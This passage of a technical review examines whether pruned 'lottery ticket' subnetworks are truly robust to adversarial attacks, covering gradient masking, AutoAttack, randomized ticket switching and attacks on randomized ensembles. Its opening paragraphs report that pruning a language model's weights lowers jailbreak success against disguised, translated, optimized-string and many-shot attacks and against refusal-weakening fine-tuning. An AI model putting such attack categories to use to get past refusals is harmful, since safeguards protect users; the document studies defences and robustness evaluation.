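The mask cut the success rate of every attack by more than half, even though the search used no jailbreaks. But the pruned model refused twice as many harmless requests, and its score on a test of general usefulness fell from 8.07 to 7.13 out of 10. Some of the protection may come from refusing more often. Comparing the pruned model with one that refuses as many harmless requests would show how much protection the choice of weights adds.

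*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested pruning against a wider range of attacks. Pruning made answers less harmful when attackers disguised the request, translated it, added an optimized string, or filled the prompt with many examples of harmful answers. It also helped after further training on harmless data, which can weaken a model's refusals.

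## Strong attacks and masked gradients

Many of the robust accuracies in the preceding sections were measured with PGD, which looks for adversarial examples by following gradients. In gradient masking, a network's gradients vanish or point the wrong way, so PGD fails and the network looks robust even though adversarial examples lie close by. Fu and colleagues searched for their tickets with a seven-step PGD attack and tested them mainly with a twenty-step one, so some of the measured robustness might not hold against a different kind of attack.

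### How gradients mislead an attack

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine recent defences and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partly.

They traced the masking to three causes. Some defences include a step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding each pixel to one of a few levels. Others change the image or the network at random on every run, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. Others use such a long chain of computations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large.

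An attacker can work around all of these. For a step without a gradient, the attacker runs the real step forwards but treats it as a smooth function when computing gradients, as edge-popup does to update its scores. For a random defence, the attacker averages gradients over many runs. One of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke this way was a form of pruning that dropped random neurons at test time, and its accuracy fell to 0% at $\epsilon = 8$. Sehwag and colleagues cite it as a case where pruning gives a false sense of security.

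Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a network's gradients may be masked:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- An attack that uses no gradients succeeds more often than one that does.
- Random perturbations turn up adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- Accuracy stays above zero even with no limit on the perturbation.
- Raising the perturbation limit barely lowers accuracy.

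In each case, an attacker with more information or freedom does no better than one with less, which suggests that adversarial examples exist but the attack fails to find them. The five checks are only a first screen, because a network can pass all of them and still have masked gradients.

### What AutoAttack adds to PGD

PGD has settings that someone must choose, and a bad choice makes a network look better than it is. Gilles's attack, with steps that added up to no more than the perturbation limit, was probably an example. Croce and Hein (2020) designed AutoAttack to remove these choices and to avoid depending on any single method. Liu and colleagues list its four parts:

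1. AutoPGD with the usual cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps. It starts with large steps and shortens them when progress stalls.
2. AutoPGD with a different loss, for 100 steps towards each of several chosen wrong classes.
3. FAB, also for 100 steps, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer.
4. Square, which uses no gradients. It alters random square patches of the image, keeps the changes that help, and may query the network 5,000 times.

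An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Masking that stops one attack raises the score only if the other three fail too. The Square attack is particularly useful against masking because it uses only the network's outputs.

Even so, AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* describes an attack that lets the perturbation exceed the limit and then brings it back inside. On 105 robust models, it succeeded more often than AutoAttack while cutting the time for forward and backward passes by factors of 38.3 and 15.9. The AutoAttack figures below could therefore be somewhat lower under a stronger attack.

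### Does mask search hide gradients?

A finished ticket contains none of the usual sources of gradient masking. Its mask is fixed, so the ticket is an ordinary network of convolutions, normalization layers and ReLUs in which many weights are zero. It has no random component unless the defender switches between masks. The search uses approximate gradients only to update the scores, so they don't affect PGD.

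The search could still favour masks that make PGD fail over masks that are robust, because either kind can lower the loss on the images PGD produces. Adversarial training has the same weakness. Networks trained against a one-step attack sometimes end up resisting only that attack and have almost no accuracy against PGD.

If this happened in mask search, it would most likely happen with a one-step attack. Liu and colleagues' one-step search on CIFAR-10 did not collapse. Its subnetworks had 40.77% accuracy under AutoAttack, about four points below those from their PGD search. Fu and colleagues also used a one-step search for their ImageNet tickets. Their PGD-20 results rule out such a collapse on ImageNet, but they ran their stronger tests only on CIFAR-10.

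### When the outputs are too large

Very large outputs can mask gradients in a network with no unusual components at all. To see how, take a network with two classes, and let $g$ be the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one. The cross-entropy loss and the size of its gradient are

$$L = \ln(1 + e^{-g}), \qquad \left|\frac{dL}{dg}\right| = \frac{1}{1+e^{g}}$$

At $g = 2$ the gradient is 0.12. Multiplying all the weights in the last layer by 20 raises the gap to 40, and the gradient falls to about $4 \times 10^{-18}$. The scaling doesn't change which score is larger for any image, so the network makes the same decisions and has the same adversarial examples.

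PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so in exact arithmetic even a gradient this small would do no harm. The trouble comes from rounding. Let $z_c$ and $z_w$ be the scores of the correct and wrong classes, and $p_c$ and $p_w$ the probabilities the network gives them. The gradient for a pixel $x$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = p_w \frac{\partial z_w}{\partial x} - (1-p_c)\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x}$$

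The two factors $p_w$ and $1 - p_c$ are equal in theory, but in the single-precision arithmetic that networks commonly use, $p_c$ rounds to exactly 1 once the gap exceeds about 17. The second term then disappears, while the first remains because single precision can represent a very small $p_w$ accurately. PGD then follows only the gradient of the wrong class's score and ignores the correct class's score.

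Suppose that slightly brightening a pixel raises the correct score by 3 and the wrong score by 1. The attacker should darken that pixel, which would narrow the gap by 2. Without the second term, which covers the correct score, PGD brightens the pixel and widens the gap by 2. At gaps of around 100, the first term, which covers the wrong score, also rounds to zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow.

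This has happened with defensive distillation, which trained a network with its outputs divided by a large constant, then removed the division at test time, making the outputs very large. The defence looked robust until Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked it with losses based on the difference between scores, whose gradients do not vanish.

Liu and colleagues' weights of +1 and −1 can have the same effect, because without pruning they can multiply the outputs by 16. A gap of 2 then becomes 32, well into the range where rounding corrupts the gradient. With pruning, the factor is

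$$\sqrt{\frac{n(1-r)}{2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs to the last layer (512 in this example) and $r$ is the share of weights removed.

The factor also depends on how the mask divides its weights between layers. If $r$ is the last layer's own pruning rate, removing 99% of the weights from every layer reduces the factor to 1.6. With Liu and colleagues' preferred rule, $p = 0.1$, the last layer of their 34-layer network keeps about three-quarters of its weights even at 99% overall sparsity, so the factor is about 14. This rule gave the best subnetworks, so they too would have produced very large outputs if Liu and colleagues had not added a normalization layer just before the loss.

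Liu and colleagues attribute the 4 to 13 points that this layer adds to better gradients for the scores. Another possible reason is that the search runs PGD, which large outputs would weaken, so without the layer the search might use only weak adversarial images. Their experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

AutoAttack's second part avoids the problem with a loss that doesn't depend on scale, the difference of logits ratio. Its basic form is

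$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_y$ is the correct class's score and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest scores. If the correct class scores 3 and the next two score 1 and −1, the loss is $-2/4 = -0.5$. Multiplying every score by 20 gives $-40/80$, which is the same. The gradient with respect to the image is unchanged too, and with no exponential in the formula, it doesn't vanish as the scores grow. The version that aims at a chosen wrong class has a slightly different denominator but the same property.

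### AutoAttack on robust scratch tickets

Fu and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 tickets with AutoAttack and with Bandits, an attack that uses only the network's outputs to estimate the direction in which to perturb an image. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Weights kept | ResNet18, AutoAttack, $\epsilon = 8$ | ResNet18, AutoAttack, $\epsilon = 12$ | ResNet18, Bandits, $\epsilon = 8$ | WideResNet32, AutoAttack, $\epsilon = 8$ | WideResNet32, AutoAttack, $\epsilon = 12$ | WideResNet32, Bandits, $\epsilon = 8$ |
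|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, adversarially trained | 46.39 | 41.13 | 66.99 | 49.66 | 44.97 | 69.28 |
| 5% | 45.75 | 41.43 | 61.18 | 48.90 | 44.76 | 66.04 |
| 10% | 45.30 | 40.84 | 63.82 | 43.91 | 43.67 | 67.97 |
| 20% | 42.55 | 37.97 | 65.47 | 46.80 | 43.75 | 68.54 |
| 30% | 45.14 | 39.94 | 65.03 | 48.91 | 44.53 | 67.75 |
| 50% | 42.19 | 37.75 | 64.10 | 48.28 | 42.35 | 66.80 |
| 70% | 42.18 | 37.80 | 60.17 | 44.46 | 39.04 | 67.08 |

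At $\epsilon = 8$, the tickets that keep 5% of the weights are within a point of the trained dense networks under AutoAttack. If gradient masking in the tickets were severe, AutoAttack would have lowered their accuracy much more than that of the dense networks.

PGD overestimated the robustness of some tickets more than that of the dense networks, though. Going from PGD-20 to AutoAttack lowers the dense ResNet18's accuracy by 3.8 points and its 20% ticket's by 5.6. For WideResNet32, the dense network loses 2.6 points and the 10% ticket about 7.4. This affects the claim that tickets surpass trained networks of similar size, because the 10% WideResNet32 ticket is 1.14 points more robust than the dense ResNet18 under PGD-20 but 2.48 points less robust under AutoAttack.

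The 5% WideResNet32 ticket still beats the dense ResNet18 by 2.51 points, a comparison Fu and colleagues emphasize. But the 20% ResNet18 ticket scores about 2.6 points below both the 10% and 30% tickets for no obvious reason. When scores vary this much between tickets, a lead of 2.51 points is hard to rely on.

Bandits was much less effective than AutoAttack, leaving every network above 60% accuracy. If the tickets' gradients were badly misleading, an attack that doesn't use gradients should have come closer to AutoAttack or beaten it. Bandits was relatively more effective against the sparsest ResNet18 ticket, which scored 5.8 points below the dense network under Bandits and 0.6 points below it under AutoAttack. But Bandits causes few misclassifications, so accuracy under it stays close to natural accuracy, and a ticket that classifies fewer clean images correctly will score lower for that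 reason alone.

Fu and colleagues also used Carlini and Wagner's attack, with a limit on how much each pixel could change. Its loss uses differences between class scores, so the attack still works when a network's outputs are large. At $\epsilon = 8$, accuracy under this attack was 48.99% for the dense ResNet18 and 48.07% for the 5% ticket. For the 10% WideResNet32 ticket, accuracy was 51.47% under this attack and about 51.4% under PGD-20. Large outputs therefore do not seem to explain these tickets' robustness.

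Another check for masked gradients is to test the ticket on adversarial images made for a different network. The 20% ticket from the adversarially trained dense ResNet18 had 66.78% accuracy on images made for the dense network, but 48.11% when PGD-20 attacked the ticket directly. The direct attack was much stronger, as expected if the ticket's gradients are informative.

### Results that look too good

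The results at $\epsilon = 12$ are harder to accept. Raising the perturbation limit from 8 to 12 should expose many more adversarial examples, but the dense ResNet18 loses only about a ninth of its accuracy, falling from 46.39% to 41.13%.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) give ImageNet figures for comparison in *Robustness (Python Library)*. Their ResNet50 trained at $\epsilon = 4$ scored 33.58% at that limit and 13.13% at $\epsilon = 8$. A network they trained at $\epsilon = 8$ scored 19.63% at that limit. Fu and colleagues raised the limit by half, which here would mean going from $\epsilon = 4$ to $\epsilon = 6$. Interpolating between the ImageNet figures suggests that this would lose about a third of the accuracy for a network trained at the lower limit, and a little under a quarter for one trained at the higher limit. ImageNet is a different problem from CIFAR-10, so this is only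 a rough guide, but a loss of a ninth is small compared with either estimate.

Fu and colleagues do not specify in the paper or its supplement which networks this column describes. They searched for tickets at $\epsilon = 12$ elsewhere in the paper, so they may have trained and searched separately for this column too. Judging by the ImageNet comparison, retraining would explain only part of the small drop. The attack may also have failed to use the larger limit properly. Whatever the reason, it applies to the dense networks too, so the small drop is not evidence that the tickets in particular mask their gradients.

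The WideResNet32 ticket with 10% of its weights stands out even in this column. It drops only 0.24 points, from 43.91% to 43.67%, while the other WideResNet32 tickets lose between 3 and 6. An error in the first figure is a more likely explanation than gradient masking, although barely any loss from a larger limit is one sign of masking. The 43.91% is 3 to 5 points lower than the results for the 5% and 20% tickets, yet all three score about the same under Carlini and Wagner's attack. A single wrong digit, such as 43.91 for 48.91, would explain both the low score and the small drop. Fu, Yu and colleagues print the same number in *Supplementary Materials of Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, so comparing the two versions of the table doesn't show whether it is wrong. If it is a misprint, the 10% ticket still beats the dense ResNet18 under AutoAttack.

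The AutoAttack results also cast doubt on the tickets' large advantage under $L_2$ attacks. An $L_2$ limit of 2.00 allows every perturbation within the per-pixel limit of 8/255, so a network's true accuracy under the $L_2$ limit cannot exceed its AutoAttack accuracy at $\epsilon = 8$. It should be much lower if the additional perturbations help the attacker.

| Network | AutoAttack, $\epsilon = 8$ | PGD, $L_2$ limit 2.00 | Difference |
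|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, adversarially trained | 46.39 | 39.04 | 7.35 |
| ResNet18 ticket, 5% kept | 45.75 | 42.25 | 3.50 |
| ResNet18 ticket, 20% kept | 42.55 | 42.51 | 0.04 |
| WideResNet32, adversarially trained | 49.66 | 34.66 | 15.00 |
| WideResNet32 ticket, 5% kept | 48.90 | 45.96 | 2.94 |
| WideResNet32 ticket, 20% kept | 46.80 | 43.51 | 3.29 |

On the dense networks, PGD did clearly better in the larger region than AutoAttack had done in the smaller one, but on the 20% ResNet18 ticket it did almost no better. The tickets may have few additional adversarial examples in the larger region, but it seems at least as likely that $L_2$ PGD missed many. Running the $L_2$ version of AutoAttack on the same tickets would show which explanation is right. Until then, the nine-point advantage over the dense WideResNet32 is weak evidence of extra robustness.

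### Reruns by other groups

Liu and colleagues ran Fu and colleagues' published code on CIFAR-10 with 99% of the weights removed. They tested the resulting tickets with AutoAttack at $\epsilon = 8$ and also tried adding their own normalization layer before the loss.

| Network | Dense, adversarially trained | Robust scratch ticket, 1% kept | The same with a last normalization layer |
|---|---|---|---|
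| ResNet18 | 41.50 | 31.98 | 33.27 |
| ResNet34 | 43.26 | 34.95 | 37.23 |
| ResNet50 | 43.24 | 35.40 | 34.71 |

The rerun's ResNet18 ticket is 9.5 points below its dense network, whereas Fu and colleagues' 5% ticket was only 0.6 points below theirs. Both comparisons use AutoAttack, so the larger gap is not due to a stronger attack exposing false robustness. However, the rerun kept a fifth as many weights and searched for 100 epochs instead of 160.

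When Liu and colleagues' own search kept the same share of weights in every layer, as Fu and colleagues' method does, going from 95% to 99% sparsity led to a 6.6-point drop, with the attack and the length of the search unchanged. That is most of the difference between the two comparisons. The shorter search and ordinary variation could easily account for the rest.

At this sparsity, the ResNet34 ticket is a worse classifier in general than the dense network, but AutoAttack overturns about the same share of each network's correct answers. In the rerun, the ticket classified 65.93% of images correctly without an attack and 34.95% under attack, so 53% of its correct answers survived. The dense network had 80.99% natural accuracy and 43.26% robust accuracy, so 53% of its correct answers survived too.

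The normalization layer changed the rerun results by between −0.7 and +2.3 points, so large outputs were evidently not a major problem for these tickets. This is expected because their weights are signed constants.

Liu and colleagues' result with equal shares at 80% sparsity is probably the best evidence that untrained subnetworks can be truly robust. It comes from a different group, with a different search recipe and AutoAttack as the main test. The subnetwork reached 43.23%, almost identical to the trained dense network's 43.26%. The dense baseline was not especially strong, since the same architecture reached 49.07% with TRADES, but that affects only the comparison, not the subnetwork's own robustness.

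Piras and colleagues had much less success with Fu and colleagues' method. Their ResNet18 tickets reached only 14% to 17% robust accuracy, which they report as about 15 points short of the original results. Compared with the AutoAttack table above, the shortfall is nearer 30 points. A stronger test is unlikely to be the reason, since Liu and colleagues' ResNet18 ticket kept almost 32% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with 99% of its weights removed. A difference in the search is more likely. The method seems sensitive to its settings, so anyone using it should check the accuracy they get instead of assuming it matches the published figure.

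### How many pruning methods have faced AutoAttack

Piras and colleagues found that testing was weak across the field. Of the 26 methods they counted for making networks sparse and robust, only nine were tested with AutoAttack in their original papers. For the other 17, readers must rely on PGD results.

The exact count is uncertain. The survey's table marks ten methods, not nine, as tested with AutoAttack, and it lists robust scratch tickets as untested, although Fu and colleagues report AutoAttack results in an appendix. Elsewhere, the survey lists only two of the methods with available code as untested, and robust scratch tickets are not among them. Correcting these details would raise the count slightly, but most of the methods would still be untested.

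Leaving out AutoAttack matters more for some results than for others. Robust accuracy is usually a few points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, and the gap is similar for an adversarially trained network and its pruned version. The evidence is thinner for claims that a mask creates robustness in a network that had none. Fu and colleagues tested their natural robust trained tickets, which are subnetworks of ordinarily trained networks, only with PGD-20.

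### Stronger attacks and certificates for pruned networks

Sehwag and colleagues tested their HYDRA networks more thoroughly than most. Their standard test was a 50-step PGD attack with ten random restarts. Increasing the steps to as many as 1,000 made little difference, even for networks with 99% of their weights removed. With 100 restarts, a VGG16 with 95% of its weights removed lost another 0.6 points, and the dense VGG16 lost another 0.7.

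AutoAttack lowered the dense VGG16's robust accuracy from 51.9% to 48.3% and the pruned network's from 48.7% to 44.8%. These drops, 3.6 and 3.9 points, are similar, so removing 95% of the weights did not make the gradients noticeably more misleading. However, Sehwag and colleagues adversarially retrained the surviving weights after pruning, so the results are stronger evidence about sparse networks in general than about masks over weights left unchanged.

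Robustness certificates do not depend on the strength of an attack. Sehwag and colleagues computed one kind with CROWN-IBP, a training method that bounds how much each layer's outputs can change when the input changes. On a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, removing 90% of the weights raised certified accuracy at $\epsilon = 2$ from 45.5% to 47.0%, and natural accuracy from 58.0% to 59.1%. Masked gradients cannot inflate the certified figures because the proof does not use gradients of the loss. However, the surviving weights were again retrained.

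One of their masks reached a certificate of 53.0% in a VGG16 trained only on clean images, with no further training. This is the certificate most directly relevant to masks, because it shows that a mask alone can produce real robustness.

That result applies only to the subnetwork's majority vote over noisy copies of an image, because randomized smoothing does not certify its answer on the image itself. Sehwag and colleagues used 10,000 copies of each image and allowed a 0.1% chance that a given certificate is wrong. The certificate also covers only small perturbations, so the evidence for the 43.5% robust accuracy that another mask reached at $\epsilon = 8$ in the same dense network still comes from PGD. An AutoAttack result for that mask would be valuable.

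Neither Fu and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report certificates for subnetworks with random weights. Randomized smoothing would be a practical way to get them because it treats the network as a black box, so it works with any architecture. The search for a subnetwork would use noisy images instead of adversarial images made with PGD, which would make each update much faster. The certificate would hold even if the subnetwork's gradients were misleading.

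## Switching at random between subnetworks

A ticket is a fixed network, so an attacker who has a copy can tailor an attack to the subnetwork that will make the prediction. Fu and colleagues propose R2S (Random RST Switch) to make this harder. One random network holds several robust scratch tickets (RSTs), each with its own mask and remaining ratio, and the defender picks one at random for every prediction. The attacker may know all the tickets but can't know which one the defender will pick.

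Fu and colleagues use six tickets, which keep 5%, 7%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 30% of the weights. Each prediction runs only one ticket, so switching adds no computation. Each extra ticket requires storing only a mask, and they report a storage overhead of about 3% of the model's parameters. That is the size of one uncompressed mask, at one bit per 32-bit weight, and six would take about 19%.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, with all attacks at $\epsilon = 8$.

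| | ResNet18, dense | ResNet18, R2S | WideResNet32, dense | WideResNet32, R2S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural accuracy | 81.73 | 77.49 | 85.93 | 81.87 |
| PGD-20 | 50.19 | 63.93 | 52.27 | 67.55 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 48.99 | 54.02 | 54.16 | 58.55 |
| AutoAttack | 46.39 | 51.92 | 49.66 | 56.06 |

With ResNet18, R2S is 13.74 points more accurate than the adversarially trained dense network under PGD-20 and 5.53 points more accurate under AutoAttack, but its natural accuracy is 4.24 points lower. On CIFAR-100, it raises accuracy under PGD-20 from 26.94% to 41.01% and lowers natural accuracy from 56.88% to 52.12%.

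The defence also works without random weights. When Fu and colleagues switched between subnetworks of an adversarially trained network instead, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.84 points higher and natural accuracy 1.58 points higher.

### Where the gain comes from

R2S relies on attacks transferring poorly between tickets. Fu and colleagues measured this transfer by running PGD-20 on one ResNet18 ticket and giving the altered images to another. Each row below is the ticket they attacked, and each column is the ticket that made the prediction.

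| Attack made for | 5% kept | 7% kept | 10% kept | 15% kept | 20% kept | 40% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% kept | 45.8 | 69.3 | 70.2 | 66.0 | 72.6 | 72.2 |
| 7% kept | 62.5 | 47.0 | 68.0 | 64.1 | 70.1 | 70.0 |
| 10% kept | 62.6 | 67.2 | 47.0 | 63.4 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| 15% kept | 63.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 | 47.2 | 71.2 | 70.7 |
| 20% kept | 63.3 | 66.9 | 66.8 | 63.5 | 47.8 | 68.3 |
| 40% kept | 62.9 | 66.7 | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.2 | 46.8 |

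When the attacked ticket also makes the prediction, accuracy averages 46.93%. When a different ticket does, it averages 67.31%.

In the PGD-20 test, the attacker draws a ticket at random and attacks it, and the defender draws one independently. With $n$ tickets, the two draws agree once in $n$ times. If $a$ is the matched accuracy and $t$ the transferred accuracy, the expected accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,a + \frac{n-1}{n}\,t = \frac{1}{6}(46.93) + \frac{5}{6}(67.31) = 63.92$$

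The reported figure is 63.93%. Its agreement with the estimate from the transfer results is partly luck, though only slightly, because those results include a ticket with 40% of the weights where R2S uses one with 30%. The tickets are individually less robust than the dense network, and the whole gain comes from the attacker targeting the wrong ticket five times in six.

By the same formula, two tickets would score about 57% and twenty about 66%, although no individual ticket would be any more robust. The figure therefore depends on how many tickets the defender has and on the attacker using only one of them. Choosing the target more carefully barely helps the attacker, since always attacking the 40% ticket would lower accuracy only to 62.7%.

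An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly is more likely to succeed. If an altered image fools only one of the six tickets, each try has a one in six chance of getting a wrong answer, and the chance of at least one wrong answer in six tries is about 67%.

### Attacks on all the tickets at once

Since the attacker knows all six tickets, a more serious test is to look for one perturbation that works against as many of them as possible. Fu and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks of this kind, both based on PGD-20. One, expectation over transformation (EOT), averages the gradients from all the tickets at each step. The other, which they call Ensemble, averages the tickets' outputs and attacks the combined network.

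On CIFAR-10, R2S with ResNet18 had 57.59% accuracy under EOT and 59.05% under the Ensemble attack. With WideResNet32, it had 64.98% and 62.10%. The stronger attack on each network cut R2S's lead over the dense version by about half for ResNet18, to 7.40 points, and by about a third for WideResNet32, to 9.83 points.

Surprisingly, AutoAttack brought R2S lower than either adaptive attack did, to 51.92% with ResNet18. Single tickets score about 45% under AutoAttack. If the AutoAttack attacker also drew one ticket at random, the formula above implies a transferred accuracy of about 53%, far below the 67% for PGD-20. AutoAttack's images may transfer much better, or the defender may have switched tickets during the test. In the second case, R2S would need lucky draws against all four attacks on the same image, and 51.92% would understate its accuracy on a single prediction. Either way, the adaptive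 attacks need a closer look.

### Why averaged gradients can fail

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, studied classifiers that draw one network at random for each prediction, as R2S does. They proved that PGD on the averaged loss (the EOT attack) can miss an adversarial perturbation even when the networks are linear classifiers.

Their proof uses two classifiers that pull in opposite directions. For a simple version, let the input be a single number $x$ and let the classifiers' scores be

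$$f_1(x) = 1 + x, \qquad f_2(x) = 1 - x$$

where a positive score is a correct answer. The input is $x = 0$, both classifiers are right, and the attacker may change $x$ by up to 2. Moving to $x = 2$ gives the second classifier a score of −1, so the random classifier is now wrong half the time. But at $x = 0$, the gradients of the two losses are −0.27 and +0.27. Their average is zero, PGD stays where it is, and the test reports 100% accuracy.

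Starting PGD from a random point would solve this case, since any small displacement makes one gradient larger than the other. But in general, the perturbation with the highest average loss may still not cause the most errors. For example, an input might have two coordinates, both starting at zero, and scores of $0.9 - x_1$ and $0.9 - x_2$. The attacker can make any change of length up to 1.

- Moving by 1 along the first coordinate gives scores of −0.1 and 0.9. The first classifier is wrong, and the average cross-entropy loss is 0.54.
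- Moving by 0.71 along both coordinates gives both classifiers a score of 0.19. Both are still right, but the average loss is 0.60.

The averaged gradient points between the two decision boundaries, and PGD follows it to an input that both classifiers label correctly. More steps or restarts would only make PGD reach such an input more reliably. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's experiments with real networks, measured accuracy was 62.95% after adding ten random restarts, up from 61.10%.

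Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), works on the networks one at a time, starting with the one the defender draws most often. For each network, it estimates the smallest change that would make the network misclassify the image, and combines the direction of that change with the perturbation found so far. It keeps the new perturbation only if expected accuracy doesn't rise, whereas PGD uses the loss to evaluate perturbations. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that for linear classifiers that are all initially correct, ARC finds an adversarial perturbation whenever one exists. For neural networks, ARC treats each network as approximately linear near the current image and has no such guarantee.

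They tested ARC mainly on boosted adversarial training, a defence by Pinot and colleagues that picks one of two networks at random. The first network is adversarially trained in the usual way, and the second is trained on adversarial images made to fool the first. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 8$, in percent.

| Architecture | One adversarially trained network, PGD | Random pair, PGD on the averaged loss | Random pair, ARC |
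|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
| VGG-16 | 49.02 | 57.82 | 42.93 |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73 | 61.61 | 47.43 |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88 | 63.86 | 48.65 |

Under ARC, an apparent gain of 9 to 15 points becomes a loss of 3 to 6. Part of that loss arises because ARC is also a slightly stronger attack on single networks. It lowers the single ResNet-20's accuracy to 42.36%, so with the same attack on both, the random pair is less than two points worse. Testing against an attacker who draws one network at random and runs PGD on it also overestimated robustness. The 63.93% for R2S comes from this kind of attacker.

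### Does the criticism apply to R2S?

Neither Fu and colleagues nor Dbouk and Shanbhag ran ARC on R2S, so R2S's accuracy under ARC is unknown. The collapse of Pinot and colleagues' defence is a poor guide to how R2S would perform, because that defence's second network has 0% accuracy when attacked directly, while each R2S ticket keeps about 47% under PGD-20.

A closer comparison is an ensemble of ResNet-20 networks that Dbouk and Shanbhag trained adversarially from different random initializations. Each network had about 62% accuracy under $L_2$ attacks. The gap between ARC and PGD on the averaged loss was fairly small, so the EOT figure for R2S may not be badly wrong. But the real benefit was also small, with eight networks gaining less than 3 points over one.

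Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when drawing at random can help. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be two classifiers' adversarial risks, meaning the share of images on which an attacker can make each one wrong. Let $p$ be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either classifier but has no single perturbation that fools both. Random switching is more robust than the better of the two classifiers exactly when

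$$p > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|$$

The best choice is then to draw each with probability one half, which gives a risk of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - p)$$

If the condition fails, the defender should always use the better classifier. This explains the trouble with Pinot and colleagues' pair, because the second network's risk is 100%, which makes the difference on the right side of the condition very large.

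R2S does much better by this criterion. Its tickets differ by at most about two points in accuracy under PGD-20, so even a small $p$ would make switching better than using one ticket. Matching the dense ResNet18's 50.19% would require a larger $p$. Two tickets with 47% accuracy each would have a combined accuracy of 47% plus half of $p$, so $p$ would have to be at least 6.4%.

In the transfer results, the perturbation PGD found for one ticket often fails on another, but a different perturbation might fool both. An image counts toward $p$ only if no perturbation within the limit fools both, so these results don't show how large $p$ is.

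For $M$ classifiers with risks in increasing order, $\eta_1 \le \dots \le \eta_M$, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that the risk of any random mixture lies in the range

$$\min_{k}\frac{\eta_k}{k} \;\le\; \eta \;\le\; \eta_M$$

This range is the tightest that the individual risks alone can give. The upper limit guarantees that R2S is at least as robust as its weakest ticket. The lower limit is very optimistic, since it would allow six tickets with risks of about 53% to reach a combined risk of 9%, which is lower than their error rate on unmodified images.

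Gains in practice are much smaller. In the 2023 experiments, which used ARC throughout, one adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 48.72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Drawing at random from four independently trained networks gave 51.43%. BARRE, a method designed for random switching, trains each new network on images that attack the whole current ensemble, including the new network. With four networks it reached 52.13%, and natural accuracy rose from 80.96% to 83.54%. The later networks were less robust on their own, down to 43.09% for the fourth, so the method gives up some individual robustness to make the networks fail on different perturbations.

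If six tickets gained about as much from switching as four independent networks did, R2S with ResNet18 would score about 50%, roughly the same as the dense network. This estimate is rough because the tickets share one set of random weights, which might make them more alike than separately trained networks, but their masks differ widely in density, which might make them less alike. Running ARC on the six tickets would show whether the estimate is right, and it takes little computation. A version of ARC for many classes took under four minutes on one graphics card to test two-network ensembles on all 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images.

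### Combining tickets from several architectures

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Stochastic Ensemble with Adversarial Robust Lottery Ticket Subnetworks*, extended R2S to forty tickets. They found ten in each of four random networks (ResNet18, ResNet34, WideResNet32 and WideResNet38), each keeping between 7% and 70% of the weights. For each prediction, the defender randomly picks which architectures to use, then draws either one ticket (65% probability) or two (35%) from each, for a maximum of eight. The defender then adds up their outputs.

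The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 in percent. They attacked the random defences with EOT based on PGD-20, at $\epsilon = 8$.

| Defence | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, dense | 81.73 | 51.2 |
| WideResNet32, dense | 85.93 | 52.3 |
| R2S with ResNet18 | 78.06 | 57.6 |
| R2S with WideResNet32 | 82.34 | 64.7 |
| Tickets from four architectures | 87.01 | 67.72 |

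The mixed ensemble scores best on both measures. Peng and colleagues say it is robust because attacks transfer even less well between architectures than within one, but they measured only a modest difference. ResNet18 tickets had 65.5% to 69.9% accuracy on adversarial images made for other ResNet18 tickets, and 66.5% to 73.6% on those made for ResNet34 tickets.

Adding up several outputs probably matters more. Individual tickets average 77.9% to 81.9% natural accuracy, depending on the architecture, while the ensemble reaches 87.01%. About 78% of the ensemble's correct answers remain correct under attack, compared with 79% for R2S with WideResNet32, so its lead over that defence comes entirely from classifying more clean images correctly. It also uses more computation whenever it draws several tickets. An ensemble of adversarially trained networks would be a fairer baseline than a single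 network.

Peng and colleagues evaluated the ensemble only with PGD on averaged gradients, the kind of attack that Dbouk and Shanbhag found unreliable. Averaging is also harder for this ensemble, since its forty tickets allow nearly ten million combinations and an attacker can sample only a few. ARC goes through every possible classifier in turn, so it would also need changes to handle that many.

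The guarantee that random switching is never worse than its weakest member also gives less protection in this design, because it applies to the combinations, and a combination can be less robust than any ticket in it. Dbouk and Shanbhag give an example with two linear classifiers, $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, and two points, $(-1, 2)$ and $(-1, -2)$, that should both get positive scores. Each classifier classifies one point correctly, but their sum, $2x_1$, is negative at both.
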